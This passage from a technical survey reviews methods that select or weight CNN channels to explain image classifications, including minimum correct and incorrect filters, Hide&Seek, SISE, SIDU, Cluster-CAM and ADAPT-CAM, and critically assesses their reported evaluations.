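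Testing each set with one run is better justified for contrastive explanations. Canizales and colleagues prove that it gives the same subset-minimal contrastive sets as the full definition, even without monotonicity. But if monotonicity fails, shrinking a set one concept at a time may stop at a set that contains a smaller contrastive one. The lists can also be incomplete because of the limits on pairs, rounds and computing time.

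The lists are still long. The three algorithms found averages of 42.5 to 547.7 abductive explanations per image for car photographs that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, using one way of erasing concepts. Shorter explanations tended to apply to more images, and in most groups ten or fewer explanations covered every image. A user could reasonably read only those.

Some of the most widely shared explanations make little sense. One of CLIP's top five for satellite photographs of annual crops was the single concept "fairy". The network may respond to a pattern in the fields that happens to have the same direction as the word, or the direction may be a poor match for the concept. A search over channels avoids the second problem because it doesn't have to match directions to words.

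## Training a model to pick the channels, and asking why not another class

A search starts from scratch for every image. A selector is instead a small model, trained on many images, that picks the channels to keep for a new image in one pass. *Have We Learned to Explain* (2021) calls this approach amortized, because a single selector serves the whole dataset but gives a different subset for each input. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) points out its main advantage, which is avoiding the many passes through the network that a separate selection for each image can take.

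### How a selector learns

Training needs gradients, and a yes-or-no decision about a channel doesn't provide any. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) compares several ways to handle this. L2X, a selector from 2018, uses a smooth approximation of the decision, but it must keep the same number of features for every input. INVASE, from the same year, lets the number vary, but it is slow to train because it uses reinforcement learning.

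Hide&Seek avoids the decision during training by replacing part of every feature:

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1-m_j)\,\hat{x}_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the feature's value, $m_j$ is a number between 0 and 1 from the selector, and $\hat{x}_j$ is drawn at random from the feature's values in the data. A second network predicts the label from the mixed values. The penalty on large masks grows during training, so the networks learn the task before the penalty pushes the selector to keep fewer features. The random values make it harder for the selector to encode the label in its choice of which features to remove. Ellinson and colleagues tested the method on tables of numbers, handwritten digits and gene data. It could also be applied to a layer's pooled activations, with each channel as a feature.

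### Minimum correct filters

Tariq, Zia and Ghafoor (2025), in *Towards Counterfactual and Contrastive Explainability and Transparency of DCNN Image Classifiers*, train a selector for the channels of an already trained network. (A journal published the work in 2022, and the preprint followed in January 2025.) The selector is a single fully connected layer that takes the 512 pooled activations from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 and outputs 512 numbers between 0 and 1. The program sets outputs below 0.5 to zero and multiplies the pooled activations by the resulting numbers.

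During training, the nonzero mask values stay between 0.5 and 1 so that gradients can adjust them. Afterwards the program rounds them to 1, so the mask either leaves a channel unchanged or switches it off. Tariq and colleagues call the channels that stay on "minimum correct filters".

Training freezes the original network and adjusts only the selector. With $b_k$ for the mask value of channel $k$, the selector minimizes

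$$L_{\text{MC}} = L_{\text{CE}}(c) + \lambda \sum_k b_k - \sum_k b_k F_k w^c_k$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which falls as the masked network becomes more confident in class $c$. The second penalizes every channel that stays on, and the third rewards channels that add a lot to the score of $c$. As printed, the formulas give the third term two minus signs, which would make it penalize large contributions. This seems to be only a misprint, since the kept channels contributed more when training included the term.

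In the six-channel network with $\lambda = 2$, selecting a channel adds a penalty of 2 and a reward equal to its contribution to A. Only channels 1 and 2, which contribute 4 and 3, have rewards larger than the penalty, so the best set is {1, 2}. Without the last term and with $\lambda = 0.1$, the best set would be {2}. Tariq and colleagues describe minimum correct filters as a contrastive explanation, but the reward for a high class score favors any feature that supports the class, including those a rival class shares, such as channel 1.

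The VGG-16 sorts photographs from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset into 200 species. Tariq and colleagues replaced its fully connected layers with average pooling and one linear layer, then fine-tuned the whole network. Its accuracy was 99.0% on the training images and 69.5% on the test images. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) reports 79.4% for a VGG-16 on the same dataset, so the network used here is not strong.

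With the linear ending, there is also little reason to train a selector, because ranking the contributions already gives the best set for a class score. A selector would be more useful in earlier layers. Tariq and colleagues say the method works for any layer, but they apply it only to the last one.

Each selector also works for only one class, so covering all 200 species takes 200 selectors. Training one takes 200 passes through 5,994 images, or about 1.2 million evaluations. A full backward search over 512 channels takes 131,328 runs per image, so in an earlier layer, a selector would take less work than searching after about ten images of its class.

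### Minimum incorrect filters

People who ask for an explanation often have an alternative in mind. *Counterfactual based Saliency Map Towards Visual Contrastive Explanations for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2023) cites a survey of social science research which found that most explanations answer the question "Why P, rather than Q?"

For this question, Tariq and colleagues train a second selector. It outputs an amount $\delta_k$, zero or more, to add to each pooled activation so that the network predicts a chosen class $d$. Its loss has two terms:

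$$L_{\text{MI}} = L_{\text{CE}}(d) + \lambda \sum_k \delta_k$$

The channels with a positive $\delta_k$ are the minimum incorrect filters. They come with new values, which the contrastive sets from logic lack. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) adds a witness to those sets, meaning an example with the other prediction.

In the six-channel network, raising channel 4 by just over 1/3 is enough to change the prediction to B. Each unit added to channel 4 lowers A's score by 1 and raises B's by 0.5, so an increase of 1/3 closes A's lead of 0.5. Raising any other channel would not change the prediction, because channels 2, 5 and 6 help A, and channels 1 and 3 help both classes equally. Lowering channel 2 by just over half a unit would also change the prediction, but the selector can only raise channels, so it can identify a feature of B that was too weak but not a feature of A that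 was too strong.

A second limitation is that the smallest addition that changes the prediction depends more on the weights than on the photograph. With two classes and a linear last layer, it always raises the channel whose weight for the target most exceeds its weight for the other class. In the earlier image where channel 1 supplied all the activation in the shared cell, the network predicted B by a margin of 2.5. The smallest addition that gives A raises channel 6 by just over 1.25, although the image differs from the original only in channels 1 and 2. With 200 classes, the target's score has to exceed 199 others, so the photograph has more influence on the choice of channels.

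*Looking in the mirror* (2025) lists realism among the properties of a good counterfactual, along with reaching the target class and staying close to the original. The loss above covers only the other two, so minimizing it may produce activations that no photograph would. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* reduces this problem by taking its edits from a real photograph of the other class. On the bird dataset, changing the prediction took 5.3 edits on average when the other species had similar attributes and 7.4 when it was chosen at random.

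*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) edits learned directions instead of single channels. In one example, a ResNet-18 classified a scene as a driveway with 69% probability. Removing the road from the activations didn't change the predicted class, but replacing the road with the direction for a building changed the prediction to an apartment building, with 22% probability. Replacing the building in the original scene with an airplane changed the prediction to a runway, with 57% probability.

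### Blackbirds, cowbirds and tree branches

Tariq and colleagues' main example is a red-winged blackbird that the network recognized with a probability of 99.9%. With only 13 selected channels on, the probability was still 99.8%. The three most active of the selected channels were filters 295 and 399, which responded to the red spot on the wing, and filter 5, which responded to the belly.

The second selector then changed the prediction to bronzed cowbird, also with 99.9% confidence. Among the channels it raised most, filter 15 responds to the cowbird's red eye and filter 158 to the bluish tinge on its wings. Filter 297 responds to the black neck, which both birds have.

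Altering the activations changes the prediction by design, so Tariq and colleagues also edited the photograph. Recolouring the eye left the prediction unchanged. Adding a bluish patch to the wing changed it to cowbird with a probability of 53%, and making both edits raised that probability to 82%. This is better evidence that the features matter, but it comes from one photograph, and they didn't test an unrelated patch of colour for comparison.

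In another case, the network mistook a red-winged blackbird for a myrtle warbler, with 92% probability. The most active of the minimum correct filters, number 504, responded to tree branches in the background. It also responded mostly to branches in the three warbler photographs that activated it most. The second selector raised 13 channels to get the right species, with 91% probability. Two of the top three respond to a red spot, but the spot on this bird was orange. When the researchers painted it red, the network recognized the blackbird with 96% probability.

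Repainting the spot confirms that its colour mattered. The evidence about the branches is weaker because it shows where filter 504 was active but not what the network would have predicted without it. The network ends in a linear layer, so the filter's contribution to the margin between warbler and blackbird would have been easy to compute.

### Users' ratings and annotated parts

Tariq and colleagues asked ten experts and 30 people with little knowledge of computer vision to rate explanations from Grad-CAM, from the selectors and from SCOUT, a heatmap method for comparing two classes. After an introduction, participants saw the network's decisions on ten test images along with these explanations.

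| Group and method | Understandability | Usefulness | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, Grad-CAM | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Non-experts, SCOUT | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Non-experts, selected channels | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Experts, Grad-CAM | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Experts, SCOUT | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Experts, selected channels | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The stated scale of 0 to 4 can't be right, because a rating averages 4.5. For non-experts, the advantage over Grad-CAM is only 0.2 to 0.4 points, with standard deviations of around 1. The experts' preference is clearer, but there were only ten of them. The study also measured satisfaction rather than the ability to predict what the network will do, and a person can be satisfied with a wrong explanation.

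The methods differed less when compared against annotations of the bird parts that distinguish each pair of species. When the rival was the network's second choice, the selected channels covered 10% of these parts, compared with 8% for SCOUT and 7% for Grad-CAM. Precision was 41% for the selected channels, 37% for SCOUT and 41% for Grad-CAM. Tariq and colleagues caution that the annotations are incomplete. For the blackbird and the cowbird, the annotations include only eye colour and leave out the wings.

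### Switching off a whole class's channels

The strongest quantitative evidence is about whole classes rather than single images. Tariq and colleagues collected the minimum correct filters for all test images of a species, switched them off and measured recall, the share of that species' images the network still recognized. As a control, they switched off 40 random channels.

| Species | Channels switched off | Recall before | Recall, random channels off | Recall, selected channels off |
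|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-winged blackbird | 31 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 30.0% |
| Bronzed cowbird | 43 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 3.3% |
| American redstart | 33 | 80.0% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow | 44 | 53.3% | 56.7% | 0.0% |
| Myrtle warbler | 37 | 53.3% | 40.0% | 6.7% |

Overall accuracy fell from 69.5% to between 66.0% and 67.7%. For the blackbird it fell to 67.6%, a loss of less than two points.

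The gap between selected and random channels is large, so the selectors do find channels that matter for the class. The control is close to size-matched but lenient, because many random channels contribute little to any given species. A tougher comparison would have used the channels with the largest contributions.

Tariq and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the selected channels represent features exclusive to the class. A drop of 1.9 points on 5,794 test images means about 110 fewer correct predictions, and only 19 of those are for blackbird images. Filter 147 is selected for nearly all blackbird images, but it is also one of the main channels in the explanation of a bronzed cowbird, where it responds to the head and beak.

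The test also provides little evidence about the 13 channels selected for one photograph. It removes 31 channels gathered from 30 images and measures whether they are necessary, whereas the selector is trained to find channels that are sufficient.

### Sixteen channels that turn almost any bird into a blackbird

The training procedure takes one target class and goes through the entire dataset. One line resets the class to the network's own prediction for each image, which would make the selector explain that prediction instead of the target class. But Tariq and colleagues say their results for the blackbird selector come from classifying all images in the dataset as red-winged blackbirds.

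| $\lambda$ | Test images classified as blackbirds | Average channels kept | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 21.9 | 0.341 |
| 2 | 99.1% | 16.0 | 0.568 |
| 4 | 98.1% | 11.4 | 0.973 |

Only 30 of the 5,794 test images, about 0.5%, show red-winged blackbirds. With the standard setting of $\lambda = 2$, the selector therefore finds, for almost any bird photograph, about 16 channels that are enough for the network to predict a blackbird. Switching off the other 496 or so channels removes the evidence for the correct species, so the prediction changes without the selector amplifying any channel.

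The same trick works on the six-channel network. With all channels on, it predicts A, but if only channel 4 stays on, A scores −2 and B scores 1. Of the 64 subsets, 16 make the network predict B, so each of these is "sufficient" for a class that the full network does not predict.

Finding 13 sufficient channels for a photograph that the network does classify as a blackbird is therefore weak evidence about how the network reached that prediction. The selector would almost certainly have found a similar set if the photograph had shown a gull. Sufficiency proves that the image activates some channels that favour blackbirds, and that the evidence for blackbirds in those channels outweighs the evidence for other species, but not that those channels decided the outcome when all 512 were on.

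The masked network's confidence is more informative than its label. A cross-entropy of 0.568 means the network typically gives blackbird a probability of about 57%, well below the 99.8% in the main example. Comparing probabilities and set sizes for real blackbirds and other birds would show how much can be learned about an image from its selected set, but Tariq and colleagues report only averages over all images.

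### Using the selected channels to find errors

If each class has typical channels, a prediction may be wrong when the image's selected channels are unusual for the predicted class. Tariq and Zia (2025), in *Leveraging counterfactual concepts for debugging and improving CNN model performance*, test this idea on the same bird classifier. For each species, they collect the minimum correct filters of all training images that the network classified correctly with a probability above 90%. They then compare each test image's filters with the collection for its predicted species and flag the prediction if the agreement is low.

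The network made 1,769 errors on the test images. One rule flagged 541 of them (31%) along with 256 correct predictions, and another flagged 680 (38%) along with 370 correct ones. About two thirds of the flagged predictions were wrong, compared with 31% of all predictions. This is probably partly because both rules skip predictions with a probability above 90%, which are less likely to be wrong. Comparing the rules with one that flags the least confident predictions would show whether the channels add useful information.

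Tariq and Zia attribute the missed errors to overfitting, which makes the channels active on test images differ from those collected in training. The selector may be another cause. If it can find blackbird channels in any photograph, it may also respond to a misclassified image by selecting a set of channels that looks typical of the wrongly predicted class.

They also retrained the network with extra loss terms that encourage each class's own channels and discourage the others. Test accuracy rose from 69.48% to 70.64%, but ordinary fine-tuning reached 70.2%. The extra 0.44 points amount to about 25 images, and 70.64% is the best of eight settings compared on the test set. Recall changed much more for some species, rising from 30% to 70% for the boat-tailed grackle and falling from 50% to 30% for the American crow.

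### Turning altered channels into pictures

A list of raised channels is hard to read, so Khan, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Counterfactual Visual Explanations (FCVE)*, turn it into an image. They freeze the classifier and train a decoder network to reconstruct images from the unaltered activations of the classifier's last convolutional layer. They then apply the two selectors' changes to those activations and decode the result. This can turn a handwritten 7 into a 9, or a T-shirt into a long-sleeved pullover.

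Khan and colleagues compared FCVE with four other methods on small images of digits and clothing. One measure was the Fréchet inception distance, which is low when generated images have similar statistics to real ones. FCVE scored 0.50 on digits and 2.02 on clothing, while the next best method scored 22.83 and 62.31. However, FCVE's images were the furthest from the originals on both datasets. On digits, their average pixel difference was 0.098, compared with 0.016 for the method whose images were closest. This is a drawback because a counterfactual should change the original image as little as possible.

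Realistic images are also poor evidence of faithfulness, because the decoder may fill in what a typical 9 or pullover looks like. Patterns on the T-shirts disappeared in the decoded pullovers. Khan and colleagues infer from this that shape matters more than pattern for telling the classes apart, but the decoder may be unable to reproduce fine patterns. Their evidence for faithfulness is the earlier recall results, which come from a different network and dataset and don't test the decoder.

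### Choosing channels by sparse regression

Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, also pay a training cost once, but they replace the selector with a linear regression. For each training image, they measure the size of every channel's activations, rescale the values within each layer and join them into one list, $x_i$. The channels can come from any layer. They then look for weights that predict the image's classes from this list:

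$$\min_W \lVert X^\top W - L^\top \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w_j \rVert_1 \le \mu \ \text{ for every class } j$$

$X$ holds the lists for all images, $L$ holds their labels, and $w_j$ holds the weights for class $j$. Limiting the sum of absolute weights to $\mu$ sets most weights to zero, and the channels with nonzero weights are relevant to the class.

For a new image, the program starts with the channels whose weights make them relevant to the predicted class. It multiplies each channel's weight by the channel's response to the image, keeps the channels with the largest products, and draws a separate heatmap for each. A feature that is important for the class but absent from the image therefore gets no heatmap.

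With $\mu = 10$, the regression kept between 28 and 248 channels, depending on the dataset and whether fully connected layers were included. Switching off the selected channels reduced accuracy more than switching off random ones. The drop was larger when the selection included fully connected layers, so the convolutional layers alone don't contain everything the prediction depends on.

The products have the same form as the contributions $w^c_k F_k$, but the weights come from the regression instead of the network. The regression finds channels that predict the correct label, but later layers may hardly use some of them. If two channels usually respond together, the regression may keep one and drop the other, regardless of which one the network relies on. The method is therefore better suited to narrowing down candidates than to establishing what caused a prediction.

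### Selecting positions instead of channels

A selector can also keep whole positions of the grid, as *Bounded logit attention* (Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer, 2022) does. A small filter scores each position from the activations of all channels there, and the method replaces positive scores with zero. During training, a softmax turns the scores into weights for pooling. After training, the network averages only the positions whose score is exactly zero, so the number of positions it uses can vary from image to image.

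Bounded logit attention solved a practical problem with L2X, which reached 96% accuracy on photographs of cats and dogs with soft masks but only 50%, the same as guessing, when it had to make yes-or-no selections. Bounded logit attention reached 99.0% on these photographs, compared with 99.1% for the network without a selector. On 200 bird species, it reached 67.2%, compared with 67.9% without a selector, and a version that ignores small weights during training reached 68.0%.

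In a study, 62 volunteers found the method's explanations more reasonable than CAM-style heatmaps in 71% of comparisons and less reasonable in 14%. They also preferred them to explanations taken from other images, by 79% to 6%.

Only the selected positions enter the final average, so the explanation is accurate about that step. But it describes a network that includes the selector, and it still only identifies locations. Like a heatmap, it would not show how channels 1 and 2 of the six-channel network divide the activation in the cell they share.

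## Methods that select channels and then merge them into a heatmap

Some methods drop or weaken certain channels in a layer before summing the layer into a heatmap. This selects channels, but the user receives only the heatmap and usually doesn't see which channels went into it.

### Weights and sets

A weighting method outputs a weighted sum of the feature maps, while a selection method outputs a set of channels. Selecting channels amounts to giving them a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. But a user can check a selection by switching off the listed channels. With a heatmap, the user can only change pixels, and hiding one pixel can change many channels at once.

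Suppose one program selects only channel 1 in the six-channel network and another selects only channel 2. Both channels have all their activation in the same cell, so their rescaled heatmaps are identical, with one bright cell and three dark ones. Any score computed from the heatmaps is identical too. But channel 2 alone keeps the prediction, while channel 1 alone produces a tie at 4.

### What each weight measures

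The best-known successors of Grad-CAM date from 2017 to 2021. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) computes its channel weights from only the positive derivatives of the class score, which improved localization and helped with photographs that show several objects of one class. A channel's weight measures how much the score would rise if the channel became more active in the places where more activity raises the score. In the six-channel network, channel 4 counts against class A and its gradient is negative everywhere, so Grad-CAM++ gives it a weight of zero and leaves it out, although the prediction depends on it.

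*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) computes each channel's weight without gradients. It enlarges the channel's feature map to the size of the photograph, rescales it to between 0 and 1, multiplies the photograph by it and runs the network on the result. The weight is the class's score on this masked photograph minus its score on a baseline image. It measures how recognizable the class is in the region where the channel is active. Channels 1 and 2 produce the same mask, so they must get the same weight. Channel 4 would also get that weight if all its activation lay in that cell.

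*Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) weights each channel by switching it off and dividing the drop in the class score by the original score. The weights are 4/6.5 = 0.62 for channel 1 and 3/6.5 = 0.46 for channel 2. These weights already include the activation, and the heatmap then multiplies them by the activation again. Channels 1 and 2 therefore add amounts in the ratio 16 to 9 in the cell they share, although their contributions to A are 4 and 3.

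LIFT-CAM comes closest to selection. In *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, Jung and Oh (2021) describe the network's output as a linear function of on/off variables, one for each channel. They argue that the coefficients should be the channels' Shapley values. LIFT-CAM approximates these values with DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and colleagues that compares activations with a reference. It then uses the values to draw a heatmap, although a program could instead list the channels with the largest values.

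### Dropping maps by gradient

SISE (Semantic Input Sampling for Explanation) discards about half of the maps before weighting the rest. Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation*, take the maps from the last layer of each convolutional block. For each map they add up the gradients of the class's confidence over all positions, which gives $\alpha_k$, and they keep the map if

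$$\alpha_k > \mu\,\max_j \alpha_j$$

The maximum is over the maps in the same layer. By default $\mu = 0$, so the rule removes maps whose average gradient is zero or negative, on the grounds that they tend to represent other classes. The remaining maps become masks over the photograph, much as in Score-CAM, but SISE gives large masks less weight per pixel. SISE makes one heatmap per block and combines them, using the deeper heatmaps to remove regions from the shallower ones.

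The rule does not depend on activation. In the six-channel network, the channels' gradients for A sum to 1, 1, 0.5, −1, 0.5 and 2. With $\mu = 0$, SISE drops only channel 4. With $\mu = 0.3$ it keeps channels 1, 2 and 6, and with $\mu = 0.5$ it keeps only channel 6, which is inactive on this image.

On a ResNet-50, SISE kept about 1,900 of 3,904 maps. Sattarzadeh and colleagues tested the heatmaps on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs that often contain several objects. They showed the network only the pixels in the brightest 15% of each heatmap and measured the average drop in its confidence, which was 30.9% for SISE, 35.4% for Score-CAM and 35.8% for Grad-CAM. On a VGG16 the gap was smaller, with 38.4% for SISE and 39.6% for RISE, a method that uses random masks. SISE took 9.21 seconds per image on the ResNet-50, compared with 18.17 for Score-CAM and 0.019 for Grad-CAM.

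They also raised the threshold to see how much speed they could gain:

| Threshold $\mu$ | Heatmap inside the object | Average drop | Images with higher confidence | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1% | 30.9% | 40.2% | 9.21 |
| 0.3 | 66.5% | 31.5% | 40.1% | 2.18 |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 33.3% | 38.4% | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 62.5% | 38.8% | 36.1% | 0.38 |

The masks take up most of the running time, so the fall from 9.21 to 2.18 seconds suggests that $\mu = 0.3$ removed roughly three quarters of the maps that $\mu = 0$ had kept. The heatmap scores hardly changed because, according to Sattarzadeh and colleagues, maps with low gradients tend to get low weights later anyway. The table starts at $\mu = 0$, so it doesn't show whether removing the negative-gradient maps helped.

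### Turning every map into a mask

SIDU (similarity difference and uniqueness) keeps every map in the last convolutional layer but reduces each one to its outline. Muddamsetty, Jahromi and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation of Black-Box Model*, set activations above 0.5 to 1 and all others to 0, enlarge the result and multiply the photograph by it. The network then computes a list of class probabilities $P_k$ for each masked photograph. With $P$ for the original photograph's probabilities, the weight is

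$$W_k = \exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert P - P_k\rVert}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\,\sum_j \lVert P_k - P_j\rVert$$

The exponential is large when the masked photograph gets nearly the same probabilities as the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls as the two sets of probabilities diverge. The sum is large when the mask produces different probabilities from the other masks. Comparing whole lists of probabilities is an advantage over Score-CAM because the weight also reflects changes in rival classes.

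The uniqueness sum can favour masks to which the exponential gives low weight. Suppose 400 of 512 masks preserve the prediction and the other 112 all change it in the same way. Each of the 400 differs from 112 masks, while each of the 112 differs from 400, so uniqueness alone would favour the 112. SIDU also shares Score-CAM's main limitation for selecting channels. It gives channels 1 and 2 the same weight because they have the same outline.

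Muddamsetty and colleagues evaluated SIDU with two common heatmap tests. Insertion adds pixels to an empty image, starting with those that are brightest in the heatmap, and a good heatmap makes the class's probability rise early. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, and a good heatmap makes the probability fall early. Each score is the area under the probability curve, so higher is better for insertion and lower is better for deletion. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, SIDU scored 0.658 for insertion, compared with 0.636 for RISE and 0.629 for Grad-CAM. For deletion, SIDU scored 0.134, RISE 0.135 and Grad-CAM 0.154.

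Grad-CAM did better than SIDU on retinal photographs that a network sorted by image quality. Its insertion score was 0.913, compared with 0.879 for SIDU, and its deletion score was 0.431, compared with 0.478. Two ophthalmologists preferred SIDU to RISE for 84% and 93% of 100 such images, but they did not compare SIDU with Grad-CAM.

Two further tests reveal less about the network. SIDU's heatmaps matched where five people looked in 100 photographs better than the other methods' heatmaps, with a rank correlation of 0.33 compared with 0.27 for Grad-CAM and 0.20 for RISE. This measures plausibility, because a network can rely on something that people don't look at. SIDU's heatmaps also changed least when Muddamsetty and colleagues added adversarial noise. But in their example the noise changed the prediction from flamingo to nematode, and a faithful heatmap for "nematode" need not resemble one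 for "flamingo".

### Keeping the best and the worst cluster

Cluster-CAM selects groups of channels. Feng, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Cluster-CAM*, sort the maps into a few clusters with K-means, an algorithm that puts similar maps together, and average the maps in each cluster. They mask the photograph with each average and record the class's score. The final heatmap uses only two of these averages:

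$$H = \beta\,\tilde F_{\text{best}} - (1-\beta)\,\tilde F_{\text{worst}}$$

Here $\tilde F_{\text{best}}$ comes from the cluster with the highest score, $\tilde F_{\text{worst}}$ from the one with the lowest, and $\beta$ balances the two. The formula omits all other clusters.

In a photograph of an elkhound and a spaniel, the third of six clusters scored highest for "elkhound" (0.261) and the fourth scored lowest (0.000). The fourth scored highest for "spaniel" (0.140), so the choice of clusters depends on the class. However, the other five clusters all scored 0.000 for "spaniel", so differences too small to show at three decimal places determined which one was subtracted.

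In a second example, a photograph of a guenon monkey, the selected cluster scored 0.910 and highlighted the forehead. Feng and colleagues conclude that the forehead is the most discriminative part. But Cluster-CAM discarded another cluster that scored 0.891, so the result doesn't show that the network depended on the selected cluster in particular.

Masking ImageNet validation photographs with Cluster-CAM's heatmaps reduced the network's confidence by 11.6% on average, compared with 12.2% for Score-CAM, 12.4% for Ablation-CAM and 17.9% for Grad-CAM (lower is better). Cluster-CAM needed six forward passes instead of 256 and took 0.38 seconds, compared with 4.65 seconds for Score-CAM. However, its heatmaps changed noticeably with the number of clusters, and the best number depended on the network and the image.

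K-means groups feature maps by where and how strongly they are active, so a cluster can mix a channel that supports the class with one that is active in the same place but opposes it. Listing the channels in the best cluster would not show which ones support the class and which oppose it.

### Damping the lower ranks

ADAPT-CAM, an input-adaptive method introduced in *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Sahar, Madni and colleagues, November 2026), replaces the cutoff with a gradual decline. It scores each channel by combining its positive gradients, how sharply its activations stand out from their surroundings, and a factor that lowers the score if the gradient changes quickly near the current activations. It then drops channels that score zero and sorts the rest.

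The program then plots the cumulative share of the total score against rank and draws a straight line between the curve's endpoints. The knee $K$ is the rank at which the curve is farthest from the line. The program multiplies the score of the channel at rank $r$ by

$$m_r = \exp\Big(-\frac{r-1}{K}\Big)$$

In the six-channel network, the positive contributions to A are 4, 3, 1 and 0.5. This rule puts the knee at rank 2 and multiplies the contributions by 1, 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22. Channel 1's share of the total rises from 47% to 64%, and channel 5's falls from 6% to 2%. The result is still a set of weights, because no positive score drops to zero.

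On 200 ImageNet photographs, the average knee was at rank 58 of 1,024 channels (5.6%) for a DenseNet-121 and rank 219 of 2,048 (10.7%) for a ResNet-50. For two vision transformers with 768 features each, it was at 41.2% and 30.3%. Sahar and colleagues hypothesize that CNNs concentrate the evidence for a class in fewer channels, but they haven't tested this. Even for the CNNs, a list that ended at the knee would be too long to read. The knee also varied widely between images on the ResNet-50, with a standard deviation of 76 channels.

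ADAPT-CAM's heatmaps had the best average scores on all four networks. On ResNet-50 with 500 ImageNet photographs, the average drop in confidence was 19.1%, compared with 41.2% for Grad-CAM++, the next best. The gain in insertion score was much smaller, from 0.523 for Score-CAM to 0.530, with a standard error of about 0.012. It is therefore hard to call the heatmaps more faithful in general.

Sahar and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately, using the DenseNet-121 and 250 photographs:

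| Version | Average drop | Images with higher confidence | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No channel selection | 16.2% | 35.5% | 0.153 | 0.636 |
| Hard cut instead of damping | 13.2% | 38.4% | 0.134 | 0.645 |
| Damping, heatmap not blurred | 13.7% | 40.8% | 0.117 | 0.665 |
| Full method | 10.9% | 42.5% | 0.106 | 0.674 |

Selecting channels clearly improves these heatmaps, and replacing the hard cut with damping improves them further, lowering the average drop by 2.3 points. But slightly blurring the finished heatmap lowers the average drop by 2.8 points, even though blurring does not affect which channels are selected.

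### Pruning to match human ratings

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (April 2026), Re Depaolini and Hasson remove channels before drawing Grad-CAM heatmaps. They wanted to know whether networks that predict human judgments also reveal what those judgments are based on. Participants had rated how authentic AI-generated images looked. The researchers froze the convolutional layers of six pretrained CNNs and trained a small network on top of each to predict the average rating. They repeated this ten times per CNN, with different starting values and splits of the 1,367 images.

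They then pruned the last convolutional layer by sequential backward selection. This method removes one channel at a time, choosing the one whose removal most reduces the prediction error, and stops when no removal reduces it further.

This version measures error as the distance from people's ratings, so it selects channels that make the network more accurate, whether or not they preserve its original prediction. It uses a whole test set of about 137 images, so it produces one subset of channels for all of them. The search stops as soon as removing channels no longer helps, so channels that make no difference stay in.

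Pruning removed between 8% and 41% of the channels, depending on the CNN. The correlation with human ratings improved most in a ResNet-50 trained with Barlow Twins, a method that doesn't use labels, rising from 0.62 to 0.80. Re Depaolini and Hasson caution that this isn't evidence of better predictions on new images, because they chose the channels using the same images they used to measure the correlation.

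The heatmaps agreed well across the ten versions of each architecture, with an average correlation of 0.99 for four of the CNNs, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. The frozen layers help explain this, since they gave all versions of a CNN the same feature maps. Between architectures, Grad-CAM heatmaps agreed only weakly to moderately. Heatmaps from a method that hides patches of the image had correlations near zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks.

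A network could show high agreement without tracking authenticity. The two VGGs were among the most consistent, but their predictions had almost no relation to authenticity once the researchers controlled for image quality (partial correlations of 0.01 and 0.03). Different architectures may also rely on different evidence, so weak agreement between them doesn't prove that any one heatmap is wrong, but it does make a single network's heatmap weak evidence about what people notice.

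Re Depaolini and Hasson compared heatmaps rather than lists of channels and pruned every version first, so the results don't show how pruning affected agreement. Although the lists differed, the heatmaps for the Barlow Twins network correlated at 0.99. Pruning removed an average of about 577 of that network's 2,048 channels, with a standard deviation of about 83.

### Whether a better heatmap means better channels

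A higher heatmap score after pruning shows that the discarded maps were not needed to locate the important region, or that they blurred it. This is a good reason to prune if the goal is a clearer heatmap, but it is poor evidence that the remaining channels are the ones the prediction depends on.

The insertion, deletion and drop-in-confidence metrics all change pixels and then run the network with every channel on. None of the published scores for SISE, SIDU, Cluster-CAM or ADAPT-CAM comes from switching off a channel that the method ranked highly. Very different sets of channels can also score almost the same, as SISE's results at $\mu = 0$ and $\mu = 0.3$ show, and a blur can raise the score without changing the set.

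The scores are also hard to compare between papers. Grad-CAM's average drop is 17.9% in Feng and colleagues' test, 35.8% in Sattarzadeh and colleagues' test on a ResNet-50, and 54.1% in Sahar and colleagues' test on another ResNet-50. The datasets and masking rules differ, so a method with a drop of 11.6% in one paper is not necessarily better than a method with a drop of 19.1% in another.

### When a threshold on the weights is enough

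Heatmap software already computes a number for every channel, so the easiest way to select channels is to keep those whose number is above a threshold. Like any ranking of single channels, this is adequate if the last layer is linear, the rival class is fixed, and the number is the channel's contribution to the margin.

Grad-CAM's weights need two adjustments to meet this condition. The first is to subtract the weights for B from those for A. In the six-channel network, this gives 0, 0.25, 0, −0.375, 0.125 and 0.5, which still ranks channel 6 first even though it is inactive. The second is to multiply these differences by the pooled activations, which gives 0, 0.75, 0, −0.75, 0.125 and 0 and correctly ranks channel 2 first. Each product is that channel's contribution to the margin divided by 4.

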